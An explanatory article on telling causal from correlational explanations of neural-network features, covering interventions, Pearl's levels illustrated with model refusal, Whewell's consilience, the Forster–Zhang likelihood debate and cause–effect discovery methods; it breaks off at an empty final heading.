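# Telling Causal from Correlational Explanations of Learned Features with Independent Data

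## What it means for a learned feature to be a cause

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Much of the work involves finding a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, and using it to explain the network's behaviour. For example, an explanation might say that a classifier labelled a photograph "cow" because of the animal's outline, or that a chatbot refused a request because an internal signal for harm was active. These are causal claims, but the evidence for them is often only correlational, since a feature can rise and fall with an output without helping to produce it. Medicine and the social sciences face the same problem when studying the effects of drugs and policies, and many of the methods for dealing with it in networks come from those fields.

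### Activations, features and interventions

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. These numbers are the network's activations. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixels and the last holds a score for each possible label. A language model starts from text and ends with a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. A neuron is a single position in one of the lists between the first and the last.

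Researchers disagree about where in these lists a feature is found. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They distinguish four uses of "feature": a single neuron, a direction, an item in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a small subnetwork that carries out one task). A direction is a set of weights, one per neuron. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the feature is present. Several directions together span a subspace, which is what Joshi and colleagues themselves mean by a feature. They treat whether a given subspace means anything to people as a separate empirical question.

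If the property has a name and labelled examples exist, researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Researchers then look at which inputs activate an item and give it a name such as "yellow feathers". The method became popular because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It may have been less necessary than it seemed, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one type of layer are as sparse a set of features as the autoencoder's items.

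Probes and autoencoders only observe a network, whereas an intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Inside a network, this can mean ablation (removing a feature's contribution), activation patching (copying in an activation recorded in another run) or steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations). *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a Tropical Kingbird, a species with a yellow chest. Suppressing the "yellow feathers" feature changes the label to Gray Kingbird, a similar species with a grey chest.

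In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing single dictionary items in an aircraft classifier changed none of its predictions, even on the fifty top examples for each item. Blurring the image had a larger effect. The items marked regions of the image that mattered, but the classifier's evidence was spread across many items.

### A cause in the world and a cause in the network

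Calling a feature a cause can mean that it tracks something that causes the label in the world, or that the network uses the feature to produce its output. A feature can be a cause in only the second sense, as when a network uses grass in the background to recognize cows, even though grass doesn't make an animal a cow.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Most photographed cows stand on grass, so a classifier can do well in training by responding to the grass. A few photographs can't establish that this classifier did so, but if it did, grass causes the network to answer "cow" even though grass is not what makes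 something a photograph of a cow.

That last clause needs some care, because pasture does have something to do with where cows are. *Generalization, geometry, and causality*, a chapter from a textbook on computational neuroscience, draws the situation as a chain, which structural equations make precise. A structural equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes and of outside noise:

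cow present = f(pasture, noise)

cow in photograph = g(cow present, noise)

The equals sign works in only one direction, so changing the right side can change the left, but not the reverse. If a farmer leads the cow back to its stable, this intervention replaces the whole first equation with "cow present = 0", and the photograph shows an empty pasture. If someone walks the cow to a beach, the cow still appears in the photograph. Pasture therefore affects the label only through the cow, and a classifier that relies on grass will fail when something other than pasture determines where the cow is.

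Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured this kind of failure on Waterbirds, a standard data set whose makers pasted pictures of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, so the background has no influence on the bird. A standard network trained only on landbirds over land and waterbirds over water reached 68.4 per cent accuracy on a test set of matched and mismatched pictures, and 33.4 per cent on the worst combination of bird and background. When 240 of the 4,795 training images were mismatched, the figures were 93.6 and 74.9 per cent. Broad training reduces the problem but does not remove it. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model that was not trained on the task and was prompted to ignore the background, scored 86.5 per cent overall and 70.6 per cent on its worst combination, though some of that gap may come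 from birds that are hard to recognise on any background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) mentions a similar problem in medicine, where pneumonia detectors may rely on metal markers in the image instead of signs of disease.

A network can learn a feature without its answers depending on it. According to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), networks that seem to rely heavily on backgrounds have still learned the features of the object itself, and retraining only the final layer is enough to make the networks use them. A probe could therefore detect cow shape in a network whose answers depend on the grass in the background.

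Mixing up the two meanings has practical consequences. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They computed two versions of a popular importance score. The version that breaks the correlations between inputs assigned body mass index no importance, which is correct if the question is about the model, because the model never receives body mass index. The version that keeps the correlations assigned it some importance, because body mass index varies with the inputs the model does receive. Chen and colleagues recommend breaking the correlations for a refused loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model responds to, and keeping them for a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response.

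Keeping a correlation does not make it a cause. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a cause in the world if setting it to another value would change the outcome. A consequence of the outcome, such as a symptom of a disease, can predict the outcome very well and still fail that test. If the model already has the intermediate step through which a remote cause acts, that cause can pass the test and add nothing to the prediction.

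Reliance on grass shows up when the setting changes. An environment is a setting that supplies data with its own distribution of the variables. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained or tested on and those it later receives. Beery and colleagues studied both with camera traps, which take pictures when animals pass. The cameras are fixed, so each location is an environment with its own background. Their classifier had an error rate of 19 per cent on new images from the locations it was trained on and 41 per cent at other locations in the same region, with the same species. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the rates to 8 and 20 per cent. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the other locations, so the scenery around the animal cannot be the whole explanation.

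### Observing a value and setting it

*A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a thermometer whose needle points up exactly when the sun is up. Anyone who sees the needle pointing up can be sure that the sun is up, so p(sun up | needle up) = 1. But pushing the needle up by hand does not affect the sun, and in this example p(sun up | do(needle up)) = 0.5.

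The same notation works for a network, with h as the representation at some layer and y as the output. Then p(y | h) is the probability of the output among runs in which h happened to take a certain value, and p(y | do(h)) is its probability when an experimenter forces h to that value and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Only p(y | do(h)) isolates what follows from h itself, because p(y | h) also reflects everything that tends to accompany h. Under Forré and Mooij's informal definition of a causal effect, X has an effect on Y if p(Y | do(X = x)) differs from p(Y) for at least one value x.

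When the two quantities differ, the reason is often a confounder, a cause shared by both variables. Countries that eat more chocolate per head also win more Nobel prizes per head (the correlation is 0.69 in Forré and Mooij's data), and national wealth could increase both. Alternatively, chocolate might improve the brain, people might eat more chocolate to celebrate prizes, or someone might have chosen countries that show the correlation.

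In a network, an earlier layer can play the part of wealth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early signal c is on for half of all prompts. A later feature h matches c 90 per cent of the time. The output depends on c by a separate route, with a refusal probability of 0.9 when c is on and 0.1 when it is off. Among runs with h on, c is on in nine cases out of ten, so

p(refusal | h on) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

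A learned feature h can predict refusal equally well in two networks but cause it in only one. In both networks, the refusal probability is 0.82 when h is on and 0.18 when it is off, and the overall refusal rate is 0.5. In the first network, h has no effect on the output, so p(refusal | do(h on)) is still 0.5. In the second, the output depends on h alone, so forcing h on gives a refusal probability of 0.82. Someone who records only h and the output will collect identical statistics from both networks, however many prompts they run.

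Randomised trials in medicine distinguish causation from correlation by assigning treatment at random, so that no confounder can influence who receives it. Researchers studying neural networks can make this distinction more easily because they can set an activation directly and run the same input again.

### Refusal at Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher level without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues find that claims in published papers are often worded at a higher level than their evidence supports. They illustrate the levels with refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request.

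At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, records whether the model refused or complied, and checks whether h predicts the result, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, the researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same distinction using tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, because carrying information does not imply playing a role in a system's processing. Harding's criteria for representation, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), therefore include a requirement that the system use the information to perform the task.

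At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value and compares the refusal rate before and after. A change is evidence that intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may have the same effect. It also does not show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

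A counterfactual question is about a single case. For example, when a model has given a harmful response to a particular prompt, we can ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse that prompt. A correct answer applies to that run and may not apply to others.

When a model picks its words at random, refusal rates cannot settle whether steering would have changed the outcome of a particular run. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two models can match on every intervention and still differ on counterfactuals. Suppose steering raises refusal on some prompt from 20 to 60 per cent, and each run draws a random number between 0 and 1. Under scheme A, the model refuses when the number is below 0.2 without steering and below 0.6 with it. Under scheme B, it refuses when the number is below 0.2 without steering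 and above 0.4 with it. Both schemes give the same refusal rates. But if the unsteered model complied on a run, the number was at least 0.2, so steering would have produced a refusal with probability 0.4/0.8, or 50 per cent, under scheme A and 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent, under scheme B.

Ravfogel and colleagues deal with this by assuming a particular form for the noise. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, considers that assumption unnecessary and would run the model again under the changed condition. Beckers has changed prompts in mind, but applied to the steering example, the rule gives 60 per cent whatever the first run produced. Without randomness, running the model again gives the counterfactual output, which nobody disputes. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, which seems too strong for a deterministic model and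 a fully specified change to its activations. Their warning is more convincing for questions about a concept, such as "would it have refused if it had not taken this for fiction?", because many different changes to the activations could count as removing the concept.

### When several explanations fit

A researcher working at the right level can still be left with more than one answer. Identifiability is whether the available evidence and assumptions single out one answer or only an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the observations and experiments at hand cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not show which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. The two invented refusal networks likewise form an equivalence class until someone forces h on.

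Good scores cannot narrow down a set of explanations if they all score well. Lin and Liu (2026) write that "validation is not identification" in *Position*, a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims about networks. Sparse autoencoders are one of their examples. A low reconstruction error shows that a dictionary describes the activations well, but does not rule out that a different dictionary would describe them about as well. They cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, so which "concepts" a network appears to contain depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

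More observations of the same kind do not help either. Flaxman and colleagues built a system that estimates causal effects from tables of purely observational data, and they worked out what happens when different causal models imply exactly the same data. As the table grows, the ideal version of their estimate approaches an average of the effects under each model, weighted by the initial assumptions. If the effect is 0 under one model and 1 under another with equal weight, the estimate approaches 0.5, which is wrong under both. A causal model and its reversal, with cause and effect swapped, can imply the same data in this way. Both then fit equally well, so choosing between them requires either an assumption that someone is prepared to defend or evidence gathered where the two models lead to different results.

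## Two models that fit equally well, and how separate data sets divide them

Two models that fit the data in hand equally well are predictively equivalent. Independent data can separate them if the data were not used to fit either model and come from conditions where the models' predictions can differ. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell called the kind of agreement such data can produce "consilience". Since 2006, philosophers have argued over whether ordinary statistics can account for consilience, using the problem of telling a cause from its effect as their test case.

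### Agreement between separate measurements

For William Whewell, an induction meant fitting a hypothesis to one class of facts. Consilience is agreement between the conclusions of separate inductions from different classes of facts. In *CONSILIENCE* (2004), a mailing-list message, the philosopher of science Forster compares it with Whewell's other tests, which are whether a hypothesis predicts the facts used to build it and whether it predicts new facts of the same kind. Whewell thought it much more impressive when a hypothesis explained facts of another kind that nobody had in mind when forming it, because "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence."

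Forster's standard example is gravity. Kepler's laws, applied to the moon, contain a constant, the square of the moon's period divided by the cube of its mean distance. Galileo's law of falling bodies contains another, the acceleration g. Galileo thought the earth's gravity did not reach the moon, so he had no reason to connect the two. Newton's theory makes both depend on the mass of the earth:

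T² / r³ = 4π² / (G × M)

g = G × M / R²

Here T is the moon's period, r its distance, R the earth's radius, M the earth's mass and G the gravitational constant. With modern values, a period of 27.32 days and a distance of 384,400 kilometres give a mass of 6.03 × 10²⁴ kilograms. An acceleration of 9.81 metres per second squared and a radius of 6,371 kilometres give 5.97 × 10²⁴. Most of the one per cent gap disappears if the equation for the moon includes the moon's mass. An error in G would change both results by the same factor, so the agreement does not depend on knowing G.

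Someone who accepted Kepler's and Galileo's laws as two unrelated truths could predict the moon's next orbit and the next falling stone as well as someone who accepted Newton's theory. In a later message, Forster (2004) explains that the two laws accommodate the agreement between the two estimates of the earth's mass but do not predict it. If the moon's orbit had implied an earth ten times heavier than the falling stone did, both laws could still have held, but Newton's theory would have failed. Forster calls the agreement a relational fact because it connects the results of two inductions.

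Copernicus had a similar argument. In a sun-centred system, Mars appears to move backwards when the earth overtakes it, which is also when the sun stands opposite Mars in the sky. Ptolemy's earth-centred system can reproduce that coincidence but does not require it. Forster uses this case to argue against Thomas Kuhn, who held that Copernicus's appeal to harmony was only aesthetic, since the new system had more circles than Ptolemy's and predicted no better. A model can also agree across classes of facts while being inaccurate within one. Kepler's laws predict the fine details of the moon's motion poorly, but they still yield a mass that agrees with Galileo's g.

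It is harder to say why the agreement should count as evidence of truth. Coko compares the answers of several nineteenth-century philosophers and notes that John Stuart Mill denied that it should. Whewell thought it made a hypothesis certain, which was too strong, since Newton's theory passed the test and still turned out to be only approximately right. Forster makes a weaker claim, that the agreement gives some reason to believe that the earth's gravity is real and acts on the moon. The connection Copernicus pointed out survived in the theories of Kepler, Newton and Einstein.

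*Unification, Explanation, and the Composition of Causes in Newtonian Mechanics* (Forster, 1988) applies the idea to causes that one effect cannot reveal. A cup stands still on a table because gravity pulls it down with a force of 2 newtons and the table pushes it up equally hard. It would stand just as still if both forces were 20 newtons. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright concluded from cases like this that we have no good reason to believe in the separate forces. Forster replied that she had considered only single events, whereas scientists measure causes as coefficients in laws that they fit to many observations, such as the refractive index in the law of refraction or the masses in the law of gravitation. He argued that it is reasonable to believe in a coefficient when its value connects with coefficients measured in other phenomena. By that standard, a spring scale would help with the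 cup, because its stiffness is known from other objects and its stretch would indicate a force of 2 newtons, not 20.

### Three objects on a beam balance

In 2007 Forster published an example small enough to check by hand. Someone weighs three objects, A, B and C, on a beam balance, first one at a time and then in pairs. The readings are 3 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, then 7 for A and B together, 9 for B and C, and 8 for A and C.

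One model gives each of the six loads its own mass, unrelated to the others. The additive model gives each object a mass and takes the mass of a pair to be the sum, so it uses three numbers to account for six readings. Statisticians compare such models by their likelihoods, the probabilities they assign to the data. Suppose each reading's error is equally likely to be any of nine values, from −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1. With the masses set to the readings above, both models give each reading a probability of 1/9, and all six together a probability of 1/9⁶, or about one in 531,000.

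Withholding the readings for the pairs separates the two models. From the single weighings of 3, 4 and 5, the additive model predicts that the pairs will read 7, 9 and 8. The model with six free masses predicts nothing about the pairs, because it needs their readings to set their masses. The additive model can also predict the single weighings from the pairs. The object that weighed 3 belongs to the pairs that read 7 and 8 but not to the pair that read 9, so its mass should be (7 + 8 − 9)/2 = 3. The single weighings and the pairs therefore give separate measurements of the same three masses, just as the moon and a falling stone give separate measurements of the earth's mass.

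If the last pair had read 6 instead of 8, the model with six free masses would have fitted as well as before, with that mass set to 6. The additive model could not have fitted, because the two objects had weighed 3 and 5, and errors of at most 0.4 are too small to explain a total of 6 rather than 8.

### Twenty trials read in both directions

Forster (2006), in *Counterexamples to a Likelihood Theory of Evidence*, had already used the idea to separate a cause from its effect. The paper argues against the theory that data bear on a choice between hypotheses only through the hypotheses' likelihoods. On this theory, data that two hypotheses make equally probable can never favour one of them. Forster described data that, in his view, favour one hypothesis even though both make the data equally probable.

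The true relation in the example is

Y = X + U

where X is a positive whole number and the error U is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. There are twenty independent trials, and X is 4 in all of them. In ten of the trials Y comes out as 3.5, and in the other ten as 4.5.

The forward model is the true one, with X as the cause. The backward model makes Y the cause, with X = Y + V, where V is again 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, whatever the value of Y. Given the values of X, the forward model assigns the observed values of Y a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Given the values of Y, the backward model assigns the observed values of X the same probability.

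When the trials are sorted by Y, however, V is 0.5 in all ten trials with Y = 3.5 and −0.5 in all ten with Y = 4.5. The backward model implies that V should be split about evenly within each group, so X should be 3 in about half of the trials with Y = 3.5 and 5 in about half of those with Y = 4.5. Neither value occurs. The backward model can be kept only by assuming that the error happened to cancel the change in Y in all twenty trials.

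In Whewell's terms, each group of trials provides a separate measurement of how V behaves, and the two measurements disagree completely. Forster concluded that anyone can tell from these data that the forward model is true and the backward model false, although the two models have equal likelihoods. The forward model has not passed a comparable test, because X never varied and so there is only one group in which to measure U.

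### The reply from likelihood

Zhang and Zhang (2015), in *Likelihood and Consilience*, reject the counterexample but keep Forster's method. They start from the view that data support or undermine a statistical hypothesis only relative to an alternative. For example, ten heads in a row count against a fair coin if the alternative is a coin with heads on both sides, but in its favour if the alternative has tails on both sides.

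On this view the two probabilities of (1/2)²⁰ are not a tie, because they are probabilities of different things. The forward model assigns probabilities to Y and takes X as given, while the backward model does the opposite. Zhang and Zhang compare this to flipping two coins twenty times each and asking whether the results favour "coin one is fair" over "coin two is fair". The flips of one coin are not evidence about the other. A proper rival to the forward model would also assign probabilities to Y, for example the same model with a probability of 3/4 for U = 0.5. The data favour the forward model over that rival by about 18 to 1.

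Forster had anticipated the complaint and completed both models by adding a distribution for the supposed cause, which gives the cause's observed value a probability of 1 in each trial. In the forward model, X is certain to be 4, and in the backward model, Y is certain to be 3.5 in the trials where it was 3.5 and 4.5 in the others. Both models now cover X and Y together, and both likelihoods are still (1/2)²⁰.

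Zhang and Zhang answer by splitting the data into Y on its own and X given Y:

| Part of the data | Probability under the forward model | Probability under the backward model |
|---|---|---|
| X, given Y | 1 | (1/2)²⁰ |
| Y on its own | (1/2)²⁰ | 1 |
| X and Y together | (1/2)²⁰ | (1/2)²⁰ |

Forster considers only how well the models fit X given Y, where the backward model fits very poorly. The backward model fully makes up for this in its fit to Y, because the modeler put the observed values of Y into it.

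Zhang and Zhang use an example from the statistician Richard Royall to explain why the compensation isn't cheating, even though it looks like it. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. The card supports the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis that the deck is normal, since the probability of drawing it is 1 under the first and 1/52 under the second. Hardly anyone would now believe in the trick deck, because it was so implausible to begin with. Similarly, people reject the backward model with its tailored values of Y because they found it incredible beforehand, not because the data count against it.

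They also object to calling the backward model "false", because the observed pattern is very improbable under that model but not impossible. Saying instead that the data favour the denial of the backward model is also a problem, because the denial covers many hypotheses. Some of them fit the data much worse than the backward model does, such as one on which X is never 4 when Y is 3.5.

In practice, nobody would use tailored distributions. Researchers usually assume that the trials are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every trial draws from the same distribution and no trial affects another. The best-fitting forward model then sets X to 4 with probability 1, and its likelihood remains (1/2)²⁰. The best-fitting backward model sets Y to 3.5 or 4.5 with probability 1/2 each, and its likelihood falls to (1/2)⁴⁰. The base-2 log-likelihoods are −20 and −40, so the data favour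 the forward model by about a million to one.

Forster had considered this version too, and called the result a mystery. The whole difference seems to come from the distribution of the supposed cause, which he thought was not an essential part of a causal hypothesis. Zhang and Zhang solve the mystery with mutual information, a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other:

I(Y, V) = average of log [ P(Y, V) / (P(Y) × P(V)) ]

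Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent. In the twenty trials, Y = 3.5 always occurs with V = 0.5. This pair has a frequency of 1/2, while independence would give it 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The logarithm is also 1 for the other pair, Y = 4.5 and V = −0.5, so the average, I(Y, V), is 1. For the forward model, I(X, U) is 0 because X never changes.

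A model that treats the cause and the error as independent multiplies their separate probabilities. If they are in fact dependent, it assigns too little probability to the combinations that occurred, and per trial the average loss in log-likelihood is exactly the mutual information. For n trials,

log-likelihood of the forward model = S − n × I(X, U)

log-likelihood of the backward model = S − n × I(Y, V)

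The term S is the log-probability of the data when each combination gets its observed frequency. It is the same for both models, since X and U together describe the same event as Y and V together. Subtracting gives

gap = n × ( I(Y, V) − I(X, U) ) = 20 × (1 − 0) = 20.

Forster objected to the backward model because its error depends on its supposed cause. In this version of the example, the likelihoods measure that dependence, so they capture the problem he identified. Zhang and Zhang say their points also apply to another example in his paper, which uses continuous variables and linear models.

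The size of the gap depends on how X varies. Suppose the twenty trials were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 10, with each value of U once at each number. A trial with Y = 4.5 could then have X = 4 or X = 5, so V takes both values equally often, as the backward model predicts. Only the trials at the two ends, with Y = 0.5 and Y = 10.5, still count against that model. For k neighbouring whole numbers, I(Y, V) is 1/k, so with k = 10 the gap falls from 20 bits to 2, or from a million to one to four to one. A wide, even spread of the cause therefore makes the backward model fit almost as well, although the forward relation still holds.

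### A line that moves between samples

With normally distributed variables, the gap disappears altogether. Take Y = X + U again, but let X be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let U be normal with mean 0, variance 1 and no dependence on X. The variance of Y is then 2, and its covariance with X is 1. A regression line has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the variable used for prediction:

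forward slope (Y from X) = 1/1 = 1

backward slope (X from Y) = 1/2 = 0.5

Both intercepts are 0. Solving the forward line for X would give a slope of 1, but the backward line has a different slope. In *Interconnected knowledge requires symmetric regression*, Taagepera (2009) regards this as a defect of regression in the social sciences, since the equations of physics work in either direction. However, the difference between the lines is useful for telling causes from effects.

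We cannot tell from one sample which line describes the causal relation. The error around the backward line is also normal and independent of Y, so the mutual information between predictor and error is zero in both directions. The likelihoods are also equal, because in this setting they depend on the variance of the cause multiplied by the variance of the error, which is 1 × 1 for the forward model and 2 × 0.5 for the backward model. A million more observations from the same distribution would make the estimates of both lines more precise, but the models would still fit equally well.

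Suppose a second sample comes from a place where X has mean 10 and variance 4, and Y still equals X + U. Then Y has variance 5, and its covariance with X is 4.

forward line: slope 4/4 = 1, intercept 10 − 1 × 10 = 0

backward line: slope 4/5 = 0.8, intercept 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 2

The forward line is the same in both samples, but the backward line changes. For a case with Y = 4, the backward line estimates X at 2 in the first sample and at 5.2 in the second. Estimating X from Y requires judging how much of an unusual Y is due to X and how much to the error, and more of it is due to X where X varies more. The backward line therefore depends on how the cause is distributed, unlike the forward line.

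The two models still fit each sample equally well, since 4 × 1 equals 5 × 0.8. The evidence comes from comparing the samples, as it did with the moon and the falling stone. Each sample gives a separate estimate of the forward slope and intercept, and the estimates agree. A supporter of the backward model would have to say that its slope, intercept and error variance (0.5 in one sample and 0.8 in the other) all changed by exactly the amounts that keep the forward line fixed.

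### What remains of Forster's claim

Forster concluded in 2006 that likelihoods and Bayesian methods cannot represent reasoning by consilience. Zhang and Zhang's result is a good answer to this for twenty independent and identically distributed trials, and a similar result holds for the two samples. If the backward model must fit both samples with a single line, its best line has a slope of about 0.96 and an error variance of about 0.96. Its base-2 log-likelihood is then lower than the forward model's by an average of 0.30 per observation. With 100 observations in each sample, the expected gap is about 61, so the likelihood ratio is around 2⁶¹ in favour of the forward model.

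But that comparison only works because both models use the same line for both samples. A backward model with a separate line for each sample fits as well as the forward model again. In the same way, Kepler's and Galileo's laws together fit the moon and the stone as well as Newton's theory does, and six free masses fit as well as three. Forster is right that the likelihood of the best-fitting version does not reflect this difference, since a model that could fit any result gets the same score as one that the data could have contradicted.

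A Bayesian can compare the models by averaging each one's likelihood over the values its free numbers might have taken. Suppose that, before any weighing, every free mass in the beam balance example was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The readings leave only one possible value for each free mass. The additive model, with three masses, had a 1/10³ chance of having the right values, and the model with six had a 1/10⁶ chance, so the averaged likelihoods favour the additive model by a thousand to one. This result is sensible, but the ratio depends on the assumed range, which the readings do not determine. With whole numbers from 1 to 20, it would be eight thousand to one.

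Likelihoodists who avoid such prior probabilities can help less here, because they usually compare only simple hypotheses, which fix every probability in advance. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) criticizes the account for this restriction. A hypothesis that leaves six masses unspecified is not simple, and neither is "some backward line or other in each sample". The broader principle that the likelihoods contain all the evidence is also disputed. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015) reports that Allan Birnbaum derived it from two widely accepted principles in 1962, Deborah Mayo challenged the proof in 2014, and Greg Gandenberger offered a new one the same year.

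So likelihoods can capture consilience, but only if we specify which parts of a model should stay the same from one data set to the next, and we can't learn that from the fit to a single data set. In the twenty trials, we specified this implicitly by assuming identical distributions, which ruled out a backward model with a value of Y tailored to each trial. Papineau (2025) asks what it is about causation that allows anyone to infer causes from probabilities. One plausible answer, which fits the examples here, is that a cause's distribution can change without changing how its effect responds to it. If so, consilience between samples tests a real feature of the causal relation, and likelihoods are one way to measure that consilience.

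### Selecting on the effect

When we compared the two lines, we assumed that whatever made the samples differ had acted on X. If it acted on Y, the same procedure gives the wrong answer.

The first sample is the same as before, with X and U both having variance 1. This time the researcher selects cases for the second sample by their value of Y, so that Y has mean 0 and variance 4 instead of 2. This over-represents cases with extreme outcomes. Medical researchers do something similar when they recruit patients with a disease and compare them with people without it.

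Choosing cases by Y does not change how X is distributed among cases with the same Y, so the backward line still has a slope of 0.5 and an error variance of 0.5. The covariance is therefore 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the variance of X is 0.5² × 4 + 0.5 = 1.5.

backward slope = 2/4 = 0.5

forward slope = 2/1.5 = 4/3

Now the backward line is the stable one, even though X still causes Y in every case, so a researcher who trusted the stable line would conclude that Y causes X. The selection created a dependence between X and U. Cases with a very high Y tend to have both a high X and a high U, so oversampling them makes high values of X and U appear together more often than in the population. The slope of the forward line then includes part of U's effect and rises above the true value of 1.

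The figures alone are not enough to identify which kind of sample this is. One also needs to know whether the second sample came from a place where X was different, from an experiment that set X, or from a search for particular outcomes. Woodward emphasises in *Flagpoles anyone?* that methods for inferring causal direction from observational data, including general algorithms built on these ideas, rest on assumptions of independence and invariance. Selection on the effect violates both assumptions, because the error is no longer independent of X and the forward relation changes.

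### Two refusal networks on new prompts

The same arithmetic applies to the two invented refusal networks, which both refused 82 per cent of the time when feature h was on and 18 per cent when it was off. Feature h caused the refusals in one network, but in the other an earlier signal, c, caused them and h only accompanied c.

Suppose a researcher now collects prompts from another source, where c is on 90 per cent of the time instead of half, while the networks stay the same. In the network where refusal depends on h alone, the refusal rates are still 82 per cent with h on and 18 per cent with h off. In the network where c drives refusal, they rise to about 89 and 50 per cent, because c is now on in half of the cases where h is off. The researcher can therefore tell the two networks apart without changing any activations. This requires a set of prompts in which c's frequency differs, but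 the researcher does not need to know what c is.

Choosing the new prompts by the networks' answers would not distinguish the two networks. If the researcher picks prompts so that the networks refuse 90 per cent of them, the refusal rate in both networks rises to about 98 per cent with h on and about 66 per cent with h off. The predictive relation therefore changes even in the network where h's link to refusal is entirely causal.

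## Testing direction by leftover noise and by stability across environments

In the last section's examples, the true equations were known, so it was easy to see which relation stayed the same. Researchers have developed two general procedures for real data, where the equations are unknown. The first uses a single data set and examines the noise left over after predicting each variable from the other. The second uses data from several environments and looks for predictors whose relation to the outcome does not change. Both depend on assumptions that researchers can only partly check against the data.

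### Regressing in both directions

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, study the smallest version of the problem. They have measurements of two variables, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations, and ask which one causes the other. They assume that one of them does, and rule out confounders, selection and feedback. Their main method also assumes an additive noise model, in which the effect is some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause:

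Y = f(X) + U, with U independent of X

The procedure has four steps.

1. Regress Y on X, and separately regress X on Y, with a method that can fit curves.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. The differences are the residuals.
3. Measure how strongly the residuals of Y depend on X, and how strongly the residuals of X depend on Y.
4. Choose the direction in which the dependence is weaker.

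Ordinary correlation doesn't work for the third step. Suppose X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and Y = X + U, where U is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5. The forward residuals are the values of U, which range from −5 to 5 whatever X is. The best backward prediction is X = 2.5 + 0.5 × Y. When Y is 5, X can be anything from 0 to 10, so the backward residuals also range from −5 to 5. But when Y is 14, X has to lie between 9 and 10, so they range only from −0.5 to 0.5. The backward residuals average zero at every value of Y, so their correlation with Y is zero, even though their spread depends heavily on Y. Mooij and colleagues therefore use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect any kind of dependence given enough data.

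Mooij and colleagues compare the scores for the two directions with each other instead of testing each against a fixed threshold, because an estimated regression curve is never exactly right, and its errors can make the residuals depend slightly on the predictor even in the true direction. They prove that a version of the procedure finds the true direction as the sample grows, provided that an additive noise model holds in one direction and not in the other.

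Shimizu and colleagues had shown in 2006 that causal direction can be recovered when the relations are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. Their method, LiNGAM (linear, non-Gaussian, acyclic model), works for many variables at once as long as no variable affects itself through a loop. It uses independent component analysis, which estimates independent sources whose weighted sums produce the observed variables. In the example above, the sources are X and Y − X. The first involves only X and the second involves both variables, so X comes first and Y depends on it.

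In 2009 Hoyer and colleagues extended the idea to curved relationships, where the direction can be found even when the noise is normal. Let X be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y be X² plus a little normal noise. The forward residuals have the same spread at every value of X. In the backward direction, each value of X is as likely as its negative at any given Y, so the best prediction of X is always 0 and the residual is X itself. This residual is close to 0 when Y is near 0, but around 3 or −3 when Y is near 9.

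### Why straight lines with normal noise give no answer

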